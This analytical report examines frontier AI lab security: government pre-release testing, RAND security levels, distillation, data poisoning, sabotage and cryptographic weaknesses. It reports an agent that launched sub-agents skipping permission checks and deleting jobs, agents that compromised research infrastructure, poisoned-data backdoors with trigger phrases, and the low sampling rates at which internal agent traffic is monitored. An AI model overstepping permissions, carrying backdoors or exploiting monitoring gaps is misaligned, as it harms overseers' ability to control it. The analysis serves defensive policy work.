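The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments", but the announcement doesn't specify whether such tests have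 taken place, who would hold the weights or whether the machines would be air-gapped.

CAISI also leads a group of experts from across government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Involving this many agencies lets the government test for many kinds of danger, but it may also expose an unreleased model to more people and systems.

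In June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* moved the government further towards secret testing by calling for a classified process to assess models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for protections against hacking and insider threats, but it has no rules on where the tests take place or whether the weights leave the developer, so an agency could test a model through an API or on its own isolated machines.

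Developers may not learn much from the results either. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a legal publication, notes that the government will share assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

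The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because outside researchers benefit from its findings. His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

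Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the clearest case for a classified facility. In 2024, the US government directed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to develop rapid tests of whether AI models increase nuclear and radiological risks. The directive called for infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests, using restricted nuclear data and secret intelligence about threats. It does not show how well the resulting systems contain a model.

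Government facilities also bring security problems. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories spread sensitive data among organisations with uneven security.

The UK institute has disclosed more about its failure than US agencies have about their normal procedures. Its incident report describes the sandbox, the number of runs and the mistakes in detail, but it covers research systems and doesn't mention air-gapped or classified tests.

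Agencies can easily justify keeping test questions secret, but they could disclose more about containment without revealing them. They could publish whether they receive copies of weights, which grade of isolation they use for each kind of test, and how many times a model has reached something it shouldn't have. The public learned about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute because those organisations disclosed them. If a similar failure happened in a classified programme, other evaluators might never hear about it and could repeat the mistake.

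## What could a state take or damage without copying the weights?

A state could gain a lot from a frontier laboratory, or set it back by months, without copying its weights. It could learn how the laboratory built its model, train an imitation on the model's answers, sabotage the training or the data centre, or decrypt messages the state has already recorded. RAND's scale for weight security covers these threats unevenly because each level is a prediction about whether the weight file will be stolen.

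### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three groups. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, improve a model's main training. Others improve the model after that training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work.

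Such methods can replace a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that pace, a developer whose methods are two years behind the leader's needs about eight times as much computing power to match the leader's performance. It could close the gap by stealing the leader's methods instead of buying chips.

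A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weight file provides only one working model. Using the method requires accelerators, data and engineers, so an amateur could do little except sell it, but a state with its own AI industry could use it. Some insights lose their value within weeks because rivals discover them independently.

Weights are hard to steal because the file is so large, but many insights don't have that protection. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Someone who glimpses a screen can learn a few lines of code or the settings of a training run. Even a hint about which approach worked can let an engineer skip the ones that failed. Large systems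 are harder to steal this way, because a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

RAND's study lists 44 routes to insights, in the same nine categories as its study of weights. Six are new:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it, which would include the recorder that prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid in a conference room
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
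- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- former employees
- poisoned training data that makes a finished model reveal what it knows

A laboratory's own AI tools can also leak insights. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer an engineer's question with details of a project the engineer has no permission to see.

### What the insight levels would demand

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each adds measures to those required by the weight level with the same number.

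| Level | Main measures it adds | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on key devices | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, formal exit procedures | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable limits on collaboration |
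| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, air-gapped networks, soundproof rooms | Travel rules, reports on relationships, reviews of publications and social media, remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work, travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

A compartment is a body of information that only a listed group may see. At ISL4, the operating system stops even a privileged user in one compartment from reading another compartment's files, so a planted employee should get only part of the recipe. The company also sets "canary traps", pieces of deliberate misinformation that help it trace a leak. It makes staff take holidays and rotate duties, because someone else doing a thief's job may discover a long-running theft.

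These rules conflict with how AI researchers work, because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. If a training run needed methods from three of them, each team would have to supply a finished component without explaining it to the others. If the run then went wrong, no single engineer could examine all of it.

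The 20 experts RAND consulted largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Both groups largely accepted that the strictest measures are expensive and necessary against states, but they disagreed about whether a company's insights are valuable enough to justify the disruption. That will vary from one insight to another. For example, it is hard to justify making a method's inventors live on site if rivals will discover the method within a month.

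A laboratory can therefore apply security levels to its insights, but it has to adopt them in addition to the levels for weights. If a developer protected its weights at SL5 but its insights only at ISL2, a well-equipped state could more easily steal the insights and get much of what it wants, though it would first have to spend time training its own model.

### Training an imitation on a model's answers

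A developer can use distillation to imitate another company's model without breaking in. It sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often use distillation legitimately on their own models, for example to make a small model behave like a large one.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on 8 September 2026 about distillation by Chinese AI companies. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation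 the core of the firms' development strategy.

According to the agencies, the firms sent some requests directly to the American companies' APIs and others through cloud providers or through resellers whose systems hide who is asking. The firms also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that get around bans on users in certain countries. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money, and software switched to another route when a company blocked one.

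The advisory makes some specific allegations, including that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. But part of its account of DeepSeek can't be right. It dates the firm's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. The list of models Moonshot AI allegedly copied includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to download. These problems weaken the details more than the general accusation.

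The American companies had already made similar complaints. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. All three compete with the firms they accuse, but they can also see the traffic to their own models. The White House made the accusation in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

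How much distillation contributed to the Chinese models is also disputed. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it also excludes earlier research and experiments, and they attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to its own algorithmic innovations. Distillation and innovation could both have contributed, since a firm needs a capable model and good methods before it can make much use of another model's answers.

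### How close distillation comes to theft

| | Stolen weights | Distilled imitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs | A way into protected systems, and chips to run the model | Accounts, a model of its own, and chips to train it |
| Abilities gained | All of them | Mainly those that the questions covered |
| Access to the model's inner workings | Complete | None |
| The original developer's safeguards | The thief can remove them from the copy | The thief must get answers past them, but need not copy them |
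| What the developer can do afterwards | Almost nothing | Close accounts and limit the next round |

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accepts that distillers can't reproduce a model's full abilities but says they can sell similar models at a lower price. He also warned that they can strip out security features.

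For commercial purposes, distillation can be almost as useful as stealing the weights. An imitator that relies on another company's answers will tend to stay behind that company, but it can follow at much lower cost. The gap between distillation and theft is larger for the most dangerous abilities. If a filter blocks answers about biological weapons, a distiller has to defeat it repeatedly to collect enough examples, whereas someone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

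Limits on outgoing data don't help against distillation. Assuming 1,000 tokens each, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would take up about 32 gigabytes at two bytes per token. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day sends that much in about 46 minutes, and the distillers could spread their collection over months.

The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and resellers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful.

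Sharing information is probably the most valuable of these. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy customer, so investigators have to find what connects the accounts. Altering answers is riskier. If the company wrongly suspected an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and the advisory reports that the Chinese firms already check the quality of their data to detect such countermeasures.

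RAND lists attempts to extract a model through its answers among the attack routes, and ISL2 restricts what a product's interface reveals about its design. But no security level can prevent distillation while a company sells useful answers to the public. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes an SL5 facility without outside customers, which would largely prevent distillation of the model inside it.

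### Poisoned data and tampered models

Sabotage may only require getting a small amount of material into a data centre, far less than the terabytes a thief has to take out. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material that a developer later trains a model on. For example, a state could publish web pages in which a rare phrase always comes before subtly flawed code. A model trained on those pages might write good code in every test but flawed code whenever the phrase appeared. A hidden response to a trigger like this is called a backdoor.

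An attacker can plant malicious web pages in the training data without access to the laboratory, because the laboratory collects the pages itself. At SL5, its own staff would carry them across the air gap. The draft standard therefore calls for outside data to be quarantined while software and people screen it, although Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to detect malicious data reliably.

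Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory collects a billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and its tools flag 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. That is about a million flagged documents, too many for people to read, but the laboratory can discard them all and lose only a thousandth of its data. The remaining data would still contain 100 poisoned documents, and reviewers who read 10,000 documents from it at random would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing one. A careful attacker would also test the poisoned documents against common detection tools before publishing them.

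The quarantine is still worth having, because it stops crude attacks and gives investigators a record of what went into the model. But the laboratory should treat the trained model as possibly compromised and limit what it can do in case it has a backdoor. The Chinese firms in the advisory also risk data poisoning, since an American company that alters its answers is in effect poisoning their training data.

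Attackers can also corrupt the software that trains a model. RAND's experts rated attacks through open-source components as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. ISL3 requires companies to audit outside code and lock the exact version they use. At ISL4, independent builds of key software from the same source code must give identical results, which makes hidden changes easier to find.

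Someone with access to the weights could alter them directly. A laboratory can detect later changes to a finished model by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and checking it before each use. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so the laboratory has no fixed version to compare them with. The signed code and two-person approval in the SL5 draft reduce the number of people who could make such a change, but they can't reveal a backdoor that the model learned from approved data.

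A tampered model could do more damage than a stolen one if the laboratory used it to write software, check other models or approve access. The attacker could then act through thousands of copies with legitimate permissions inside the laboratory.

No security level guarantees that a model is free of tampering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit their study to keeping insights secret, and cover corruption and disruption only where these affect secrecy. RAND's levels for weights are also defined by protection against theft. Many of the controls would hinder a saboteur too, but reaching SL4 doesn't mean a laboratory could stop a state from corrupting its model.

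### Attacks on power and cooling

A state that only wants to delay a rival can try to stop the machines by damaging a substation or cooling plant, or by hacking the computers that control them. This equipment may not need any connection to protected information, so rules designed to protect secrets can leave it outside the most secure area.

Repair time matters more than lost data. If a cluster saves its progress every hour, a brief power outage sets training back by at most an hour plus the time to restart. Destroying an electrical transformer or cooling plant could stop the site for months, which might be as long as the laboratory's lead over its nearest competitor. Backup generators help in a short outage but would struggle to run a very large cluster through a long one.

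Strict protection against theft can make disruption easier. At ISL5, the security rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. A saboteur who disables one of the paired encryption devices in the SL5 draft can stop traffic between sites without reading any of it. The draft's ban on direct links between weight enclaves also encourages companies to train at a single large site, which gives an attacker one target instead of several.

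Unlike data poisoning, a physical attack is hard to hide and risks retaliation, so a state would be more likely to try one in a severe crisis than in ordinary competition. RAND's security levels do not cover keeping a data centre running.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

Drives, network links, signed code and attestation rely on cryptography. On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that frontier AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes this as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

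The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) were more reassuring in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued the same day. They judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the move to the new algorithms but did not describe the discoveries.

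On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain widely used cryptographic methods while testing models it had not released. The flaws come from the mathematics behind these methods, so they were there from the start. Both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and they are keeping their methods secret.

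Outsiders therefore don't know which algorithms are affected or how much computing power an attack would take. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found few clues in the NSA's accompanying guidance. In it, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that the government had never approved for national security systems, but does not call them broken. Websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use some of these methods widely. The NSA also suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

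The recommended remedy, the post-quantum standards, is a stronger clue to where the weaknesses are. These standards replace public-key cryptography, which verifies digital signatures and lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. They do not replace symmetric encryption, which uses that key to scramble the file itself, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key methods.

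### What recorded traffic would be worth

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If the encryption's weaknesses are in its public-key methods, the value of an intercepted copy depends on how its secret key was sent.

| What the state has | What it could read after breaking the public-key method |
|---|---|
| A recording of weights crossing a network, including the exchange that set up the key | The weights |
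| A stolen encrypted drive, and a recording of the message that carried its key | The weights |
| A stolen encrypted drive whose key someone carried separately by hand | Nothing |
| Recordings of staff messages and customers' requests | Insights, conversations and perhaps passwords that still work |

A laboratory that copied its weights between data centres last year can't protect that transfer now, because new encryption algorithms only protect later transfers and the laboratory can't change or delete the attacker's copy. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped either, because the laboratory sent the file on purpose.

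Old weights lose value quickly, however. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, and the computing power needed to match it halves every eight months. If chip prices stayed the same, a developer with up-to-date methods could match it for about $600 million after six months, $125 million after two years and $5.5 million after five. A state that had to wait five years to decrypt the model would save little money, but one that could decrypt it within months would gain almost as much as from a fresh theft.

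Discoveries by AI therefore change the threat more than a distant quantum computer would. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. If a foreign laboratory's models find the same weaknesses in 2027, traffic recorded in 2026 could still contain valuable weights. Some secrets, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon, also still matter after the model has lost its commercial value, although by then there may be easier ways to obtain a similar model.

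### Forged signatures

Weak digital signatures could be more dangerous than readable archives. If attackers could forge the signatures on a weight enclave's code or an accelerator's firmware, they could run their own code on the machines without stealing the signing key. They might also forge the attestations that a key service checks before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The companies have not disclosed whether their discoveries make any of this possible.

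The NSA warns that firmware signatures, and the built-in keys a device uses to check them, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A laboratory could therefore replace its network encryption within months but have to keep vulnerable accelerators until it could afford new ones. Buyers ordering chips now have reason to ask which signature methods are built into them.

If two paired encryption devices on a link use the same vulnerable algorithm, one mathematical discovery would defeat both, even if the devices come from different suppliers.

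Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. The federal timetable is slower, with a June executive order setting deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the full migration, Matishak and Martin report. RAND's insight levels first add post-quantum encryption at ISL4, for defence against states. After the December warning, that looks too late, because a company at a lower level can also lose traffic that an attacker records today.

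The new algorithms may also need replacing. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards. It found no practical danger to today's systems but wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Anthropic and OpenAI describe the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards. The NSA still advises organisations to buy equipment with enough memory and processing power to change algorithms again.

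## How secure are the leading laboratories now?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. A company at that level should be able to stop criminal gangs, but not a major state's skilled hackers. Anthropic objects to the reviewers' methods, but concedes in its own publications that it can't stop such a state.

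### The December ratings

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), and Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), also covered the story. All three reports rely on the same Financial Times article, so they don't confirm each other. Reuters couldn't independently verify that article, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered its questions.

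Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories' spending on security doesn't match their warnings about risk. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can read a company's policies, look for exposed servers and talk to former staff, but can't check how tightly the company caps outgoing data or whether an old copy of the weights is still on a forgotten machine. The company could therefore be more or less secure than its rating suggests, depending on which controls and gaps the assessors couldn't see.

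Anthropic's standard supports a rating just below SL3, which is also meant to stop insiders. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company promises protection only against "basic" insiders, meaning people who have no access to the systems that process the weights and can't request it. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope. Anthropic may still stop many of these people, but it has not claimed to, and they are the insiders best placed to steal a model.

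OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The incident shows that an attacker with a foothold in OpenAI's network could get much further than the company intended, a situation the inner layers of an SL3 system are meant to handle. It doesn't show that an outside gang could get in, because the agents started inside the network.

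### What Anthropic says it can't stop

According to Faisal, Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers, and that it is investing heavily to be able to. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that a leading state could probably steal its models, but disagree about whether RAND knew enough to rate the company.

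A security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises three reasons why the company expects the problem to get harder:

- It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so the attackers who want them are becoming more sophisticated than the ones a company can reliably stop.
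- Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to misuse a model through the front door, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The last reason means that making public models harder to trick can increase the danger of theft, because a criminal who can easily trick a public model has little need to steal it.

The appendix on weight security lists ten controls:

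- limits on outgoing data
- two-person approval for access to the weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- physical security keys
- approval of each device
- limits on where cloud storage can be
- hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations

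This is a respectable list, and several items match RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3. But Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten items, redacted the caveats, and didn't say which items they apply to. If the caveats were spread at random, there would be only about a 13 per cent chance that neither the limits on outgoing data nor two-person approval had one. The redactions are reasonable, because a thief could use a list of exceptions as a guide, but without the caveats readers can't judge how strong any particular control is.

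### Agents that nobody was watching

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* is more specific about how the company monitors its own AI agents, which can act as insiders. According to the report, much of this monitoring happens after the agents have acted, and coverage depends on the kind of work.

| Internal AI traffic | Share that the monitors check |
|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent tools | All, but without the prompts |
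| Other extended reasoning that involves using tools | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other requests that involve using tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. The hacking incidents during Anthropic's evaluations all happened in the traffic where the monitors check 0.2 per cent of requests. If the system picks requests independently at that rate, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one of 100 suspicious requests made by an agent.

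In one incident, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many running jobs. The company learned about these agents only because of the damage.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented permissions from being skipped. Some employees and some uses of sensitive clusters are still not monitored. Deleted jobs are noticeable, but an agent that quietly copied a file might have left no trace.

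### From firm requirements to public goals

Anthropic has changed its security promises several times since 2024. An older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-3 security for models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic expected these models to need a higher standard that would protect their weights against states.

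On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. Until then the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic gives two reasons in the policy's change log. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unprotected model to make weapons, and thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's filters than from theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they didn't change the overall risk much.

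The second reason is weak. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unprotected model, which is the outcome the company feared. The number of possible thieves affects how likely that is, but not how bad it would be. Anthropic made the change in the same month it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4, so it looks as though the company adjusted the requirement to what it could deliver. The change log does not confirm this or rule it out.

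According to Anthropic's 2025 account, applying ASL-3 still involved more than 100 new security controls, including temporary, two-person approval for access to the weights. People in security and related roles made up 5.2 per cent of staff, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range the standard called for. The company warned that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect", and suggested it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks.

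Anthropic completely rewrote the policy for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps that division.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
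| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into extreme security, and complete records of critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and limits on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic therefore recommends SL4 for the two more dangerous kinds of model but does not promise to reach it, writing that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

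Even SL4 may be too low for Anthropic's goal in the last row. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft will not make even top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for a leading state, and only SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations. Anthropic partly allows for this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker, and it does not treat countries and companies that have joined a credible safety agreement as threats to each other's weights.

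In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, shown in the last row. It based this on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen from current ones. Under Anthropic's own recommendation, the industry should now be moving to something like SL4.

### The argument over the new policy

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops to improve its safety measures while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. A staff member who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year added that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety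 work.

The argument applies to theft as well as to pauses. As an invented example, suppose two laboratories have equally capable models, and a state has an independent 50 per cent chance of stealing each. It then has a 75 per cent chance of stealing at least one. If one laboratory spent heavily to make theft of its model impossible, the state's chance would fall only to 50 per cent.

Weak security at other laboratories makes one laboratory's security matter less only while their models are equal. If one laboratory is ahead, a thief can't get the same abilities from its rivals, and the leader's security matters as much as it would if it had no rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic keeps at least one model for internal use that it describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Rivals' weak security is a poor reason to leave a model like that exposed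 to states.

Anthropic keeps some firm commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a single competitor introduces a better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

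In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has given up its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. He says the commitment now holds only when Anthropic is in the lead, and only until it changes its mind. He agrees with Time magazine that the change drops the company's "flagship safety pledge". This is slightly too harsh on the July version, which also promises a delay if all competitors have stronger protection. But both promises depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic may never have, and the company acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

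In his later review of the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz was more positive about Anthropic's openness because he thought it had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He also expects the company and its competitors to change their thresholds when a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, and thinks they should need a much better reason than that.

An outside check could make such changes harder. Under version 3.4, at least one independent reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has redactions that stop readers from judging its conclusions. Reviewers see an almost unredacted version, publish their own assessment and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also ask for a review, but it didn't for the August report. Since Anthropic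 says it has met the threshold, its next report will probably need an outside review. The reviewers would judge the company's reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them to try to breach its security.

### What other laboratories have promised

Anthropic's rivals have also made promises, some less detailed. The table compares Anthropic's policy with four frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies often revise these documents, so later versions may differ. The last row covers the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

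| Laboratory | What triggers the promise | Protection promised for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, aimed mainly at non-state attackers |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet the company's own "High" standard |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical capability levels, such as automating AI research | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability |
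| Meta (February 2025) | A model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe | Access for a small team, with protection against hacking |
| xAI (August 2025) | None, since xAI presents the protection as already in place | Enough to stop a motivated non-state thief |
| Zhipu AI (May 2024) | None | Investment in security for unreleased weights, including against insiders |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it uses the same levels. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development and SL4 for one that can fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, though, the company has made its adoption of these measures depend partly on what other developers do.

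The companies also differ in the outside checks they promise. OpenAI's framework lists regular third-party audits among its security requirements, while Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reasoning only in the circumstances described above. Neither arrangement requires the company to publish how its defences perform against an attack.

Many Chinese laboratories release their models' weights for anyone to download, so a stolen copy is valuable mainly in the weeks or months before the release. These companies may still have unreleased models and methods that a foreign agency would want.

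### Anthropic's security work in 2026

Anthropic has published more about its security work than its main rivals. Since April 2026, it has been running a drive to harden its systems. It moved about 150 engineers to this work and began blocking outbound traffic by default, much as OpenAI does with its internal systems.

Anthropic's drive to harden its ordinary security took resources from longer-term research. In February, the company had set a goal of launching "moonshot" security projects to explore how it could resist the world's best-resourced attackers. One project was to model how its main work would run on isolated networks with matching physical security. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic moved the deadline for that project's first phase in May, from 15 May to 30 September, so that staff could concentrate on ordinary hardening, which it expected to improve safety more.

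In May, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. This matters because RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 both depend on isolating the weights.

By October, the company had gone further than its May comments suggested. It had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them. But it had not focused on the physical security the original plan called for.

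For its other moonshot, Anthropic built a system that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, so that an intruder could not secretly replace or alter a model. While developing it, the company began signing all the text that its models exchange internally, which exposed one extremely rare and harmless fault. Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but now uses the broader term "inference verification", because proof is only one of several ways to get strong assurance.

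Anthropic's main hardening goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it expanded the list to include physical security for its own data centres and better protection for the machines it runs directly. It also wants to have complete, central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or suspicious behaviour by people and models.

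These dates look late compared with the company's own forecasts. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens in February, Anthropic could spend about five months protecting its most valuable model to date with defences it had already decided to strengthen.

### The delay to the next model

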